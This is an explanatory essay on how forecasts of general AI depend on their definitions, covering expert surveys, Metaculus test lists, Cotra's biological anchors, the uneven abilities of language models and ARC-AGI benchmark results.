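The 2023 answers showed the opposite. Respondents put the probability for every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, but the probability for every occupation at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the results in *AI Impacts Survey* under the heading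 "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

The 2023 forecasts for single tasks show a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. The group gave even odds to AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years, or by about 2050, but to machines beating people at *every* task within 24 years. Mathematicians sometimes solve such problems, so a machine that beats them at everything ought to be able to solve one too, and the date for every task should be no earlier than the date for the hardest task. Respondents seem not to have worked out the date for "every task" by thinking through the tasks.

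Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and said they did not know its cause, but they suggested several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who feared a world war might give a later date for FAOL. This would explain most of the gap only if AI researchers in general thought such a disruption very likely.

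Another possibility is that respondents pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. A machine that writes reports and analyses data may seem close to doing "every task", whereas "every occupation" brings plumbers and nurses to mind. The survey contains some evidence against this. AI Impacts asked the FAOL respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Jobs in computing and mathematics, which are close to the respondents' own work, came up most often, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. Healthcare, management and the arts completed the top five, which included neither construction nor repair work.

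Respondents may also have missed the instruction to ignore adoption. "Full automation of labor" suggests a world in which nobody works, and laws, trade unions and customers who prefer human staff could delay that for generations after machines were able to do the work. "Every task" sounds more like a test of technical ability.

The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name one of the last occupations to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they dated "every occupation", which depends entirely on the hardest case. Respondents asked about HLMI hadn't been through these steps, and could read "every task" and imagine a very capable machine doing the usual sort of task. The FAOL respondents may have come closer to answering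 the question as written, though that does not make 2116 a good forecast.

The answers can be partly defended, but only if respondents took "task" to mean something that fits into an afternoon. A job also requires someone to decide which task comes next, notice mistakes and keep going for months. The language models of 2023 could write a paragraph, a function or a summary on request, but they could not be left to run a project. A respondent who read "task" narrowly could therefore consistently expect machines to master all tasks well before all jobs. That narrow reading is itself a framing effect, because the definition says *every* task, and running a project for a year is also a task.

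Adamczewski proposed, with moderate confidence, treating the questions about high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor as two wordings of one question and combining the answers. A combined date would stop people from quoting whichever date suits them. However, it would lie between two incompatible answers, and few respondents to either question may believe it.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

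AI Impacts found another large effect when it kept the event the same and changed only the form of the answer. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the years by which the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimated the probability that it would have happened by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Each person saw one form throughout.

Someone with a settled curve F(t) in mind would give answers that fit the same curve whether asked for years or for probabilities. But respondents asked for years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years ahead, in 2040, while those asked for probabilities, the fixed-years form, put it 34 years ahead, in 2057. The fixed-years form had produced later dates in the earlier surveys too. Grace and colleagues did not know which form was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the published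 date of 2047, a date that neither form gave by itself.

A researcher might have only a vague sense that HLMI is some way off. If she is given the years and asked for probabilities, she might say 10% within ten years, 25% within twenty and 50% within fifty, which seems cautious. If she is asked instead for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, she might say 25 years from now, because 25 years seems a long time in computing. Her view is the same in both cases, but she has to turn a vague impression into numbers, and she starts from the numbers in the question.

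Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so their 2040 date is best compared with the 2040 date from the half of the 2023 sample that answered in the same form. This comparison removes the seven-year difference between the published dates, even though the 2023 survey asked about a harder event and took place ten years later. A newspaper reader in 2017 could have concluded that experts had become two decades more pessimistic since Müller and Bostrom's poll, when the surveyors had changed the event, the question format, the averaging method and the people asked.

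The AI Impacts team expected framing effects and looked for them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it tested draft questions by having people talk aloud as they answered, and it kept every version of a question once it saw that wording mattered. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom about 15% responded. It paid participants and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views would not be the only ones to reply. These precautions improve the sample, but they cannot give respondents settled beliefs they don't have. Grace and colleagues counted the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

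### Ten groups of tasks

Survey respondents could give a late date for "every task" and still be consistent. Suppose all human work falls into ten groups of tasks. For each group, a forecaster's date for machines mastering it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a median of 2040 and a standard deviation of 10 years, so there is about a two-in-three chance that it falls between 2030 and 2050. Suppose also that the groups are independent, so progress on one is no evidence about progress on the others.

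Then the chance that machines have mastered all ten groups by year t is

P(all ten by t) = Φ((t − 2040) / 10)¹⁰,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. For 2040, Φ is 0.5, and 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.1%. For 2050, Φ is 0.841 and the chance of all ten is about 18%. It reaches 50% only in 2055, when Φ is 0.933.

The forecaster therefore expects AI to be able to do the first group of tasks around 2025, a typical group in 2040 and the last around 2055. The same forecaster will answer 2040 to a survey question about "a typical task" and 2055 to one about "every task", without changing any belief about any task.

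The choice between "most" and "every" has the same effect. If "most professions" means six groups out of ten, the expected date is about 2041, some fourteen years before the date for all ten. The same person would then give very different answers under Müller and Bostrom's definition and the AI Impacts one, even if both questions took the same form.

The result depends heavily on independence, as it did for a job made up of twenty tasks, because a single advance could speed up all ten groups at once. Statisticians measure how closely the dates move together with a correlation, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always move in step. With the same correlation ρ between every pair of groups, the expected date of the last one is

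2040 + 15.4 × √(1 − ρ),

and the first comes as many years before 2040 as the last comes after it. The figure 15.4 is the average distance, in years, between the middle and the latest of ten independent draws from this distribution.

| Correlation between groups | First group | Typical group | Last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2025 | 2040 | 2055 |
| 0.5 | 2029 | 2040 | 2051 |
| 0.9 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
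| 1 (one common cause) | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |

The contrast between narrow and general AI corresponds here to the correlation between the dates when machines master different groups of tasks. Someone who expects engineers to build a separate system for each kind of work assumes a low correlation, and so a long wait between the first success and the last, while someone who expects a general system assumes a high correlation and a short wait. They can agree on the median date for every group of tasks and still differ by ten years on when machines will do everything.

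This may explain why, between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier while the dates for single tasks moved only one. ChatGPT showed researchers one system attempting translation, programming and essay-writing, which gave them a reason to raise their estimate of the correlation. In the example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 brings the last group's date forward ten years and leaves the typical group's date unchanged. This can be at most part of the explanation, because respondents almost certainly did no such calculation, and the puzzle about the mathematical problem suggests that many did not reason from the tasks at all.

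The example cannot account for the whole gap between HLMI and FAOL either. Both events require machines to be able to do everything, so a consistent forecaster would have no reason to separate them by decades. At most, the example could explain part of the gap, if people answered the HLMI question with a typical task in mind and the FAOL question with the last one. For ten independent groups, the last date falls about one and a half standard deviations after the typical one, so a gap of 69 years would require a standard deviation of about 45 years for each group. A forecaster that uncertain would hardly have a view about any of them.

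The example's ten groups are equally difficult, but real tasks are not. If nine groups have a median of 2040 and the tenth has a median of 2100, the date for "every task" will be about 2100, however well the other nine go. Dividing the work more finely also makes the date later. With 100 equally difficult, independent groups instead of ten, it would be around 2065. A question about "every task" is in practice about the hardest task the respondent can think of, and most respondents have not listed the tasks.

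### Asking about several levels

Some researchers dropped the single threshold. In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences about five levels of transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They described the levels by the share of paid human tasks that machines could do, and published the results in 2019 in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

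The median respondent thought that machines could already do about a fifth of such tasks in 2018, and expected the share to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. They gave an even chance of 90% within 25 years and of 99% within 50, so they expected the last nine percentage points to take as long as all the progress before them. In the ten-task example, the step from nine groups to ten takes only about five years. The longer tail here suggests that respondents had a small core of very hard tasks in mind. An "every task" question would have recorded only the far end of that tail. People from a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people from the two mainstream conferences, so the answers still depended on who was asked, even when the question was about levels.

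Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reported a survey from late 2019 that used HLMI for a third event, "human-level machine intelligence". This meant that machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2060.

That is the same year that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2022 for every task. If the researchers surveyed had attended to the difference, dropping the hardest tenth of tasks should have brought the date forward. It did so by 25 years for Gruetzemacher's respondents, who saw both levels on one questionnaire. The samples differed and AI changed a great deal between 2019 and 2022, so the match could be a coincidence. It could also mean that people who see only one definition read both "almost every task" and "every task" as "a machine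 as good as a person" and give a date for that.

Zhang's team also asked some people who had taken the 2016 survey the same question again three years later. The respondents' combined 50% date for "every task" moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may not reflect a real shift in their views. But it indicates how far such a date can drift even when the same people answer the same question.

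## How did forecasting platforms and timeline models define the arrival of general AI?

Forecasting platforms need a stricter definition of general AI than surveys, which could leave "every task" a little vague because nobody was going to score the answers. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, combines them into a community forecast and, according to The Decoder, scores each person's accuracy. It can only score them if strangers can agree, perhaps decades later, on whether the event happened and on what day. Metaculus therefore replaced the idea of general AI with a short list of tests. Other forecasters dropped the category and tried to predict when AI would have particular effects on the world.

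### Two lists of tests

On 18 January 2020, a Metaculus user signing as Anthony opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to the original text in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), he began with the usual contrast between narrow and general systems and hoped that Metaculus users could tighten the very wide range of dates from expert surveys.

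A harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed on 23 August 2020. It has four tests. Manifold, where people bet play money, has a market of the same name that uses the same criteria.

| Question | Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | Pass as human at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | Score 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret |
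| Weak | SAT mathematics | Match a student at the 75th percentile, working from images of the pages |
| Weak | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play |
| Strong | Turing test | Pass for two hours, with text, images and audio, while judges try to unmask it |
| Strong | Model car | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari kit from ordinary instructions |
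| Strong | Exam questions | Average 90% on a large multi-subject question set, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Strong | Programming | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding test, at the first attempt |

Both questions also require one "unified" system to pass all four tests. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. Anthony included this rule to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together just to pass the tests. The rule gives a judge a way to apply the distinction between narrow and general AI.

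A public demonstration can settle either question, as can a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree about the weak question, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Their vote is a third way to settle the strong question. Both questions therefore depend on someone's judgement, even though they are built from tests.

### What happened to the tests

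Language models passed the Winograd test early. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy. The task is similar to Bar-Hillel's problem of the box in the pen. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of such sentences, in March 2023, and Google's PaLM 2 passed 90% two months later.

GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 75th percentile score of 600 in 2016. The original question further required the system to have trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked this for a model trained on a large part of the internet, and a later wording of the question drops the requirement.

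The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, caused a different problem because it stopped after 2019 without ever awarding its silver medal. Nobody can now run the test as Anthony described it, so forecasters have to decide what would count as equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rated this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which judges actively try to make the system fail. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a human persona, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes may not be enough. Judges in the old contests had asked chatbots Winograd-style questions, which suggests they were trying fairly hard.

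The remaining requirement was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player explores an underground temple and must do many things in the right order before scoring at all, so a program that learns from its score gets almost no guidance. In 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind program, beat a human benchmark on this game and 56 other Atari games. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the benchmark on every game, equivalent to more than forty years of continuous play. Anthony's limit of 100 hours is about 22 million frames.

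whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the weak question was settled in spirit in 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 both showed surprising generality. This is a reasonable view of where the field was heading, but those were two systems, one for text and one for games, and the "unified" rule existed to prevent anyone from adding them together. The same blogger tried video games on Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships.

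Blockchain News reported that by February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four weak tests as met, with only the Atari game left. Newer models may be able to finish it. GPT-6 Astra did well in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, although the Atari game also demands quick reactions. Somebody still has to run and publish the demonstration, and a laboratory has little to gain from playing a 1984 video game under the test's conditions.

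The strong question's exam test has become less useful over time. In December 2023 Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model averaged 90% on the question set, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had compiled from 57 subjects. The requirement of 75% in *every* subject is harder to meet, partly because some of the official answers are wrong. Researchers who checked a sample in 2024 found errors in 57% of its virology questions. A system could therefore fail the test despite knowing virology perfectly, or pass by memorising the faulty answers. Developers have mostly moved on from the APPS programming test to newer coding tests and have little reason to publish a score on it.

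Companies train their assistants to admit to being AI, which conflicts with what the two-hour Turing test requires. A company could train a model to pretend to be human for two hours, but its main reason would be to pass the test. The model car test is the only one in either list that requires a body. Progress in language models helps with it least directly, so it is the most likely to be passed last.

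### What the lists did to the forecasts

Anthony chose the four weak tests as signs of general ability. In a person they would be good signs, but language models passed the tests one at a time, years apart, and passing the first three did not bring the fourth with it. If D₁ to D₄ are the dates on which AI first passes each test, the question cannot resolve before

D = max(D₁, D₂, D₃, D₄),

and it may resolve later, because one system has to pass them all. As with "every task" in the surveys, the slowest item decides the date. Progress in conversation, common sense and mathematics stopped mattering to the answer once AI had passed those tests, however far the models went beyond the pass marks.

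Conversely, a system could satisfy the "unified" rule without being able to learn a new task, which most people would expect of a general AI. For example, a company could train a language model further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting system could discuss its own play, as the rule requires, even though it had been prepared for each task separately. The rule restricts how a system is put together but includes almost no requirements about learning.

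Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* opened when the Metaculus median for the weak question was 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it, citing the Atari game and the "unified" rule, and the date passed without the Atari requirement being met.

### How the medians moved

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The later figure matches the forecast for the strong question, which was June 2033 in late October 2025. The forecast for the weak question was October 2027 on the same day.

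The long fall in the medians reversed in 2025. In February the strong median was April 2030, and over about eight months it moved more than three years later, while models were improving quickly. New forecasters may account for part of this, since the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,800. In December 2024 the weak median on Metaculus was 11 December 2026, and over the next ten months it moved ten months later, so the event was still forecast to be two years away. People forecast this way when something could happen in any month but needs somebody to do it. If the chance is constant at about 29% a year, the median is always two years away until the event occurs.

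The wording of the questions may explain part of the fall from 2070 to 2033. RAND notes that concrete criteria set a lower bar than most ideas of AGI, and that this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. The gap between the two Metaculus questions gives a rough sense of the size of this effect. Both had "general AI" in the title, but in October 2025 largely the same community forecast dates almost six years apart for them.

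That is a large difference for a change of tests, but much less than 37 years, and a low bar would have made the date forecast in 2020 early too. The question's definition can explain a shift in the median only if its wording, or people's reading of it, changed. Some of the wording did change, because the strong question opened in August 2020 and APPS came out only in May 2021, so the programming test cannot have been part of the original text. The 2070 and 2033 figures are therefore forecasts under somewhat different rules.

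A change in how forecasters read the question probably mattered more. In 2020 a forecaster could reasonably believe that only a general AI could pass a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges, and so give a date for general AI. By 2023 it was clear that a system with uneven abilities could pass such tests one at a time, and the same forecaster could treat the question as a checklist. Their date would then move earlier even if their view of general AI had not changed. It is impossible to tell from the medians how much of the shift came from this and how much from a belief that AI was progressing faster, and nobody knows how many forecasters read the fine print. Most of the 37-year shift still looks like a response to real progress, because survey dates for a fixed definition also moved much earlier after ChatGPT.

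Looser criteria avoid the Atari problem, but they make a market's outcome depend on somebody's opinion. *Forecasting AGI* describes a set of Manifold markets on a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, including planning and learning from experience. According to the post, this definition is more subjective than Metaculus's but closer to what people mean by AGI. The "weak AGI" market was to resolve based on whether industry experts agreed, and one commenter refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased.

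### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the original definition of transformative AI, the term that Gruetzemacher and colleagues later used in their survey. It requires a change on the scale of the industrial revolution but no particular set of human abilities. A collection of narrow programs that transformed the economy would therefore qualify, but a machine that nobody used would not, even if it could do anything a person can. In 2021 he added a more specific route, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI that could carry out research itself.

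AI's effects are easier to measure than its generality. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives a tenfold acceleration in economic growth as a common test for transformative AI. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, the forecasting group Samotsvety considered an even clearer test, a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett about the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of that in every earlier year. Energy use normally grows by a few percent a year, so a 30% jump would be hard to miss or dispute.

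But Samotsvety's forecasters pointed out that economic impact probably lags behind the most advanced systems, which may be the dangerous ones. RAND separates three dates for this reason: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when society measurably changes. After factories in the United States began to electrify, productivity gains across manufacturing took another two to four decades to appear. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore agree with each other.

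### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of transformative AI. To avoid relying on intuitions about how close the field was, she started with the amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations, needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

She took her candidate answers, the "anchors", from biology. The smallest is the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (roughly 10¹⁵ a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about thirty years). The largest is an estimate of all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to intermediate cases, in which engineers train a neural network of about the brain's size, and the computation needed depends on how long a task the network must attempt before it learns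 whether it succeeded. She spread probability over the anchors to get a distribution for the requirement, R.

Cotra then projected what a developer could afford. Spending on the largest training runs would grow, computation would get cheaper, and better algorithms would get more out of each operation. Combining all three gives the effective computation available in year t, C(t), and her forecast is roughly

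F(t) = P(R ≤ C(t)),

the probability that the requirement is no larger than what somebody can buy.

Round numbers show how the answer behaves. Suppose a developer could afford 10²⁴ operations in 2020.

| Operations needed | Year reached if C grows tenfold every 3 years | Year reached if C grows tenfold every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 2029 | 2026 |
| 10³³ | 2047 | 2038 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2071 | 2054 |

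Cotra's biological anchors for the computation needed to train such a system differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, but exponential growth in computation reduces that difference to a few decades, so the growth rate matters about as much as the biology. Cotra's median forecast was around 2050 in 2020, and she moved it to about 2040 in 2022. RAND cites more recent analyses that put updated trends into such models and get about 2030.

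Cotra's forecast still relied on a single threshold in two ways. First, she defined her target by its effect on the economy, but she had to ask what one model would need to cause that effect. She pictured a single program that could do enough kinds of intellectual work, well enough, to transform the economy by itself, which is quite close to general AI. RAND lists her model under transformative AI and elsewhere reports its result as a date for AGI. Second, her calculation gives the year when somebody could afford to train such a model. That is a date for the capability, and the economic change comes later, by however long it takes to put the model to use.

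The other threshold is R. For each possible value of R, the model treats AI as transformative only above that value, so a system that can do half of the relevant work doesn't change the forecast. Yet such a system could speed up AI research, so that AI could do the rest of the work sooner. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, addressed this in 2023 with a model in which AI takes over research gradually. Under a wide range of assumptions, he found that AI might go from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace human researchers in a few years rather than decades, because each stage of automation helps to produce the next.

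## How did generality arrive in large language models?

Large language models could attempt many tasks before they could do most of them well, an order that few forecasters expected. Engineers trained a network on one narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text, and found that it could also attempt others, such as translation and arithmetic, mostly badly. Its successors improved over several years, quickly at some tasks and slowly at others that people find no harder. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.

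### From predicting text to attempting tasks

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. After each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over a text of N tokens, training lowers the quantity

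L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

which researchers call the loss.

Predicting the next token is a narrow task by any of the older definitions, but ordinary text contains many other tasks. A model that gives a high probability to "fromage" after "The French word for cheese is" has learned some French, and one that gives a high probability to "124" after "48 + 76 =" has learned some arithmetic. Any skill that helps predict the next token lowers the loss, so training can build that skill without anyone specifying it.

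In 2019 a team at OpenAI led by Alec Radford tested how much a model could pick up this way, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Their model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from eight million web pages. They gave it standard language tests that it had not been designed or trained for. To get a summary, for example, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the web write that before a summary. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched some systems trained on over 127,000 examples. Most other results were poor. Its summaries barely beat three random sentences from the article, and it correctly answered only 4% of a set of real questions people had typed into Google.

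In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Instead of training the model further for each task, they wrote an instruction into the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model complete a new case. They called this in-context learning, and it left the model's parameters unchanged.

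Giving GPT-3 a task through instructions or examples in its prompt often worked well. On one trivia test, it answered 64% of the questions correctly from an instruction alone and 71% when also given examples. The second score was at least as good as that of any system researchers had specially trained to answer from memory. On analogy questions from an old version of the SAT, GPT-3 got 65% right, compared with 57% for the average college applicant.

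Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning a task from the prompt or only recognising one it had met in training. One of their experiments is evidence for learning. They inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of each word and asked GPT-3 to recover the original word. It solved 8% of these with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Such strings are unlikely to appear often in web text, so a model that only recognised the task should have gained less from examples.

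The same set of word puzzles included an early example of jaggedness. No version of the model could reverse the letters of a word, which most schoolchildren can do. The model receives text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, so it has no direct access to individual letters.

### Instructions, images and tools

GPT-3 continued text and often did not follow instructions. When researchers asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable guess about how a web page containing the first request would continue.

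In 2022 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, described a way to make language models easier to direct. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests and ranked the model's own answers. The team trained a second network to predict the rankings, then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The smaller model probably didn't contain more knowledge, but it was easier to direct, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of its ability in a form that ordinary users found hard to reach. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by much the same method and released it in November 2022. To many people, generality therefore seemed to arrive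 suddenly, two and a half years after GPT-3.

Developers then extended the same kind of network beyond text. To handle images, they cut a picture into small patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, like the one that represents a token. OpenAI released GPT-4's image input to the public in 2023, some months after the model itself. To let a model use tools, they train it to write requests, such as a web search or a piece of code, in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out each request and adds the result to the model's text. An agent is a model that repeats this loop until it finishes the job or stops without finishing it. Vision, search and planning, which the older view would have assigned to three narrow programs, became new inputs or outputs for one text predictor.

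Models also improved when they reasoned at greater length. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found in 2022 that showing a large model a few worked solutions, instead of just the answers, raised its score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

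### Breadth before skill

Large language models became general before they reached expert level. Most writers who used the narrow and general categories had expected the opposite order, with narrow systems reaching expert level one at a time and generality coming last. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the mammogram reader fit that expectation, because each was expert at one task and could not attempt any other.

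GPT-2 could attempt almost any task that fits into text, but specialised programs beat it at nearly all of them. A forecaster who asked whether a machine had reached human level at some task would have found little to record in 2019. The useful evidence was that training a larger model on more text improved many weak abilities at once. Brown and colleagues found that average performance on 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, though they warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure.

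The pattern also counts against Pennachin and Goertzel's view that narrow work contributes little to general AI. Predicting the next word was a narrow task, but it led to broad abilities because, unlike chess, it contained many other tasks.

### An experiment with consultants

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularized the word "jagged" in 2023 with a field experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to using it well.

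About half the consultants did 18 realistic tasks on developing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. The other half analysed a business case from a spreadsheet and interview notes. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% and 70% in the two groups with GPT-4.

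The researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong while a careful person could get it right. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are, and a 2026 model may well solve this one. The experiment still matters because both assignments looked like ordinary consulting work, and the consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the business case seem to have judged it as they would a colleague.

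### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure a model's full range of abilities, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists developed the theory from over a century of statistical work on human test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten of these abilities, gave each 10 points and adapted tests that psychologists use on people.

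| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

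The total rose by 30 points, and 19 of them came from mathematics, reasoning, and hearing and speech. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. If the total kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100 about three years after GPT-5, but that would require progress on the three abilities that had not improved. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on their project page, so newer systems have no official total.

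They warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still have no lasting memory, which they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the ten separate scores. They add that developers hide such gaps with workarounds, such as pasting a company's entire code into the prompt because the model cannot remember it from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes ordinary averaging because it lets strong areas make up for missing ones. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, both models would score zero because each has a zero in at least one area.

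A deeper doubt is whether the ten abilities are the right categories for machines. Psychologists identified them by studying which skills tend to occur together in people. Nobody has shown that a machine's skills group in the same way, and the consultants' experiment suggests that they often don't. The profile describes how closely a model resembles an educated person, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure. They acknowledge that it is less suited to predicting which jobs the model can do.

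### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

The ARC-AGI tests measure generality as the ability to learn. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the first version in 2019 and argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help.

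Frontier models scored very low on each version at first, then rose quickly.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0% (2020); GPT-4o: about 5% (2024) | preview of o3: 76% to 88% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3: 3.0% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), standard set-up | all models: under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% (November 2026) |

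The early ARC-AGI-2 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which adds that scores below 5% are probably noise. The later score comes from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figure of 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes a set of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has a few keys and can click on a cell, but gets no instructions. A program making a million random moves must not be able to win any level after the first. People can solve every game, most within minutes.

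A system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. The designers square the ratio, so a system that takes ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level scores 1% on it. A score under 1% therefore does not mean that the March models could do nothing.

The software around the model also made a large difference to its scores. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set-up that kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the session. With those changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had passed the first. The ARC Prize Foundation replied that a uniform set-up makes the comparison between companies fair. Both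 sides have a point, but a forecaster who took 7.8% as the model's ability to learn would largely have been measuring how well it plays without access to its earlier reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's September scores of 62.7% and 99.9% show the same gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with its reasoning kept, needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. Instead it found an almost binary pattern, in which a model that has worked out a game's rules plays it about as efficiently as a person.

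Not all models made this jump. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November 2026, at 96.5% on the first test and 2.55% on the third. A person who could solve nearly all the grid puzzles in the first test would do much better than that on the games in the third.

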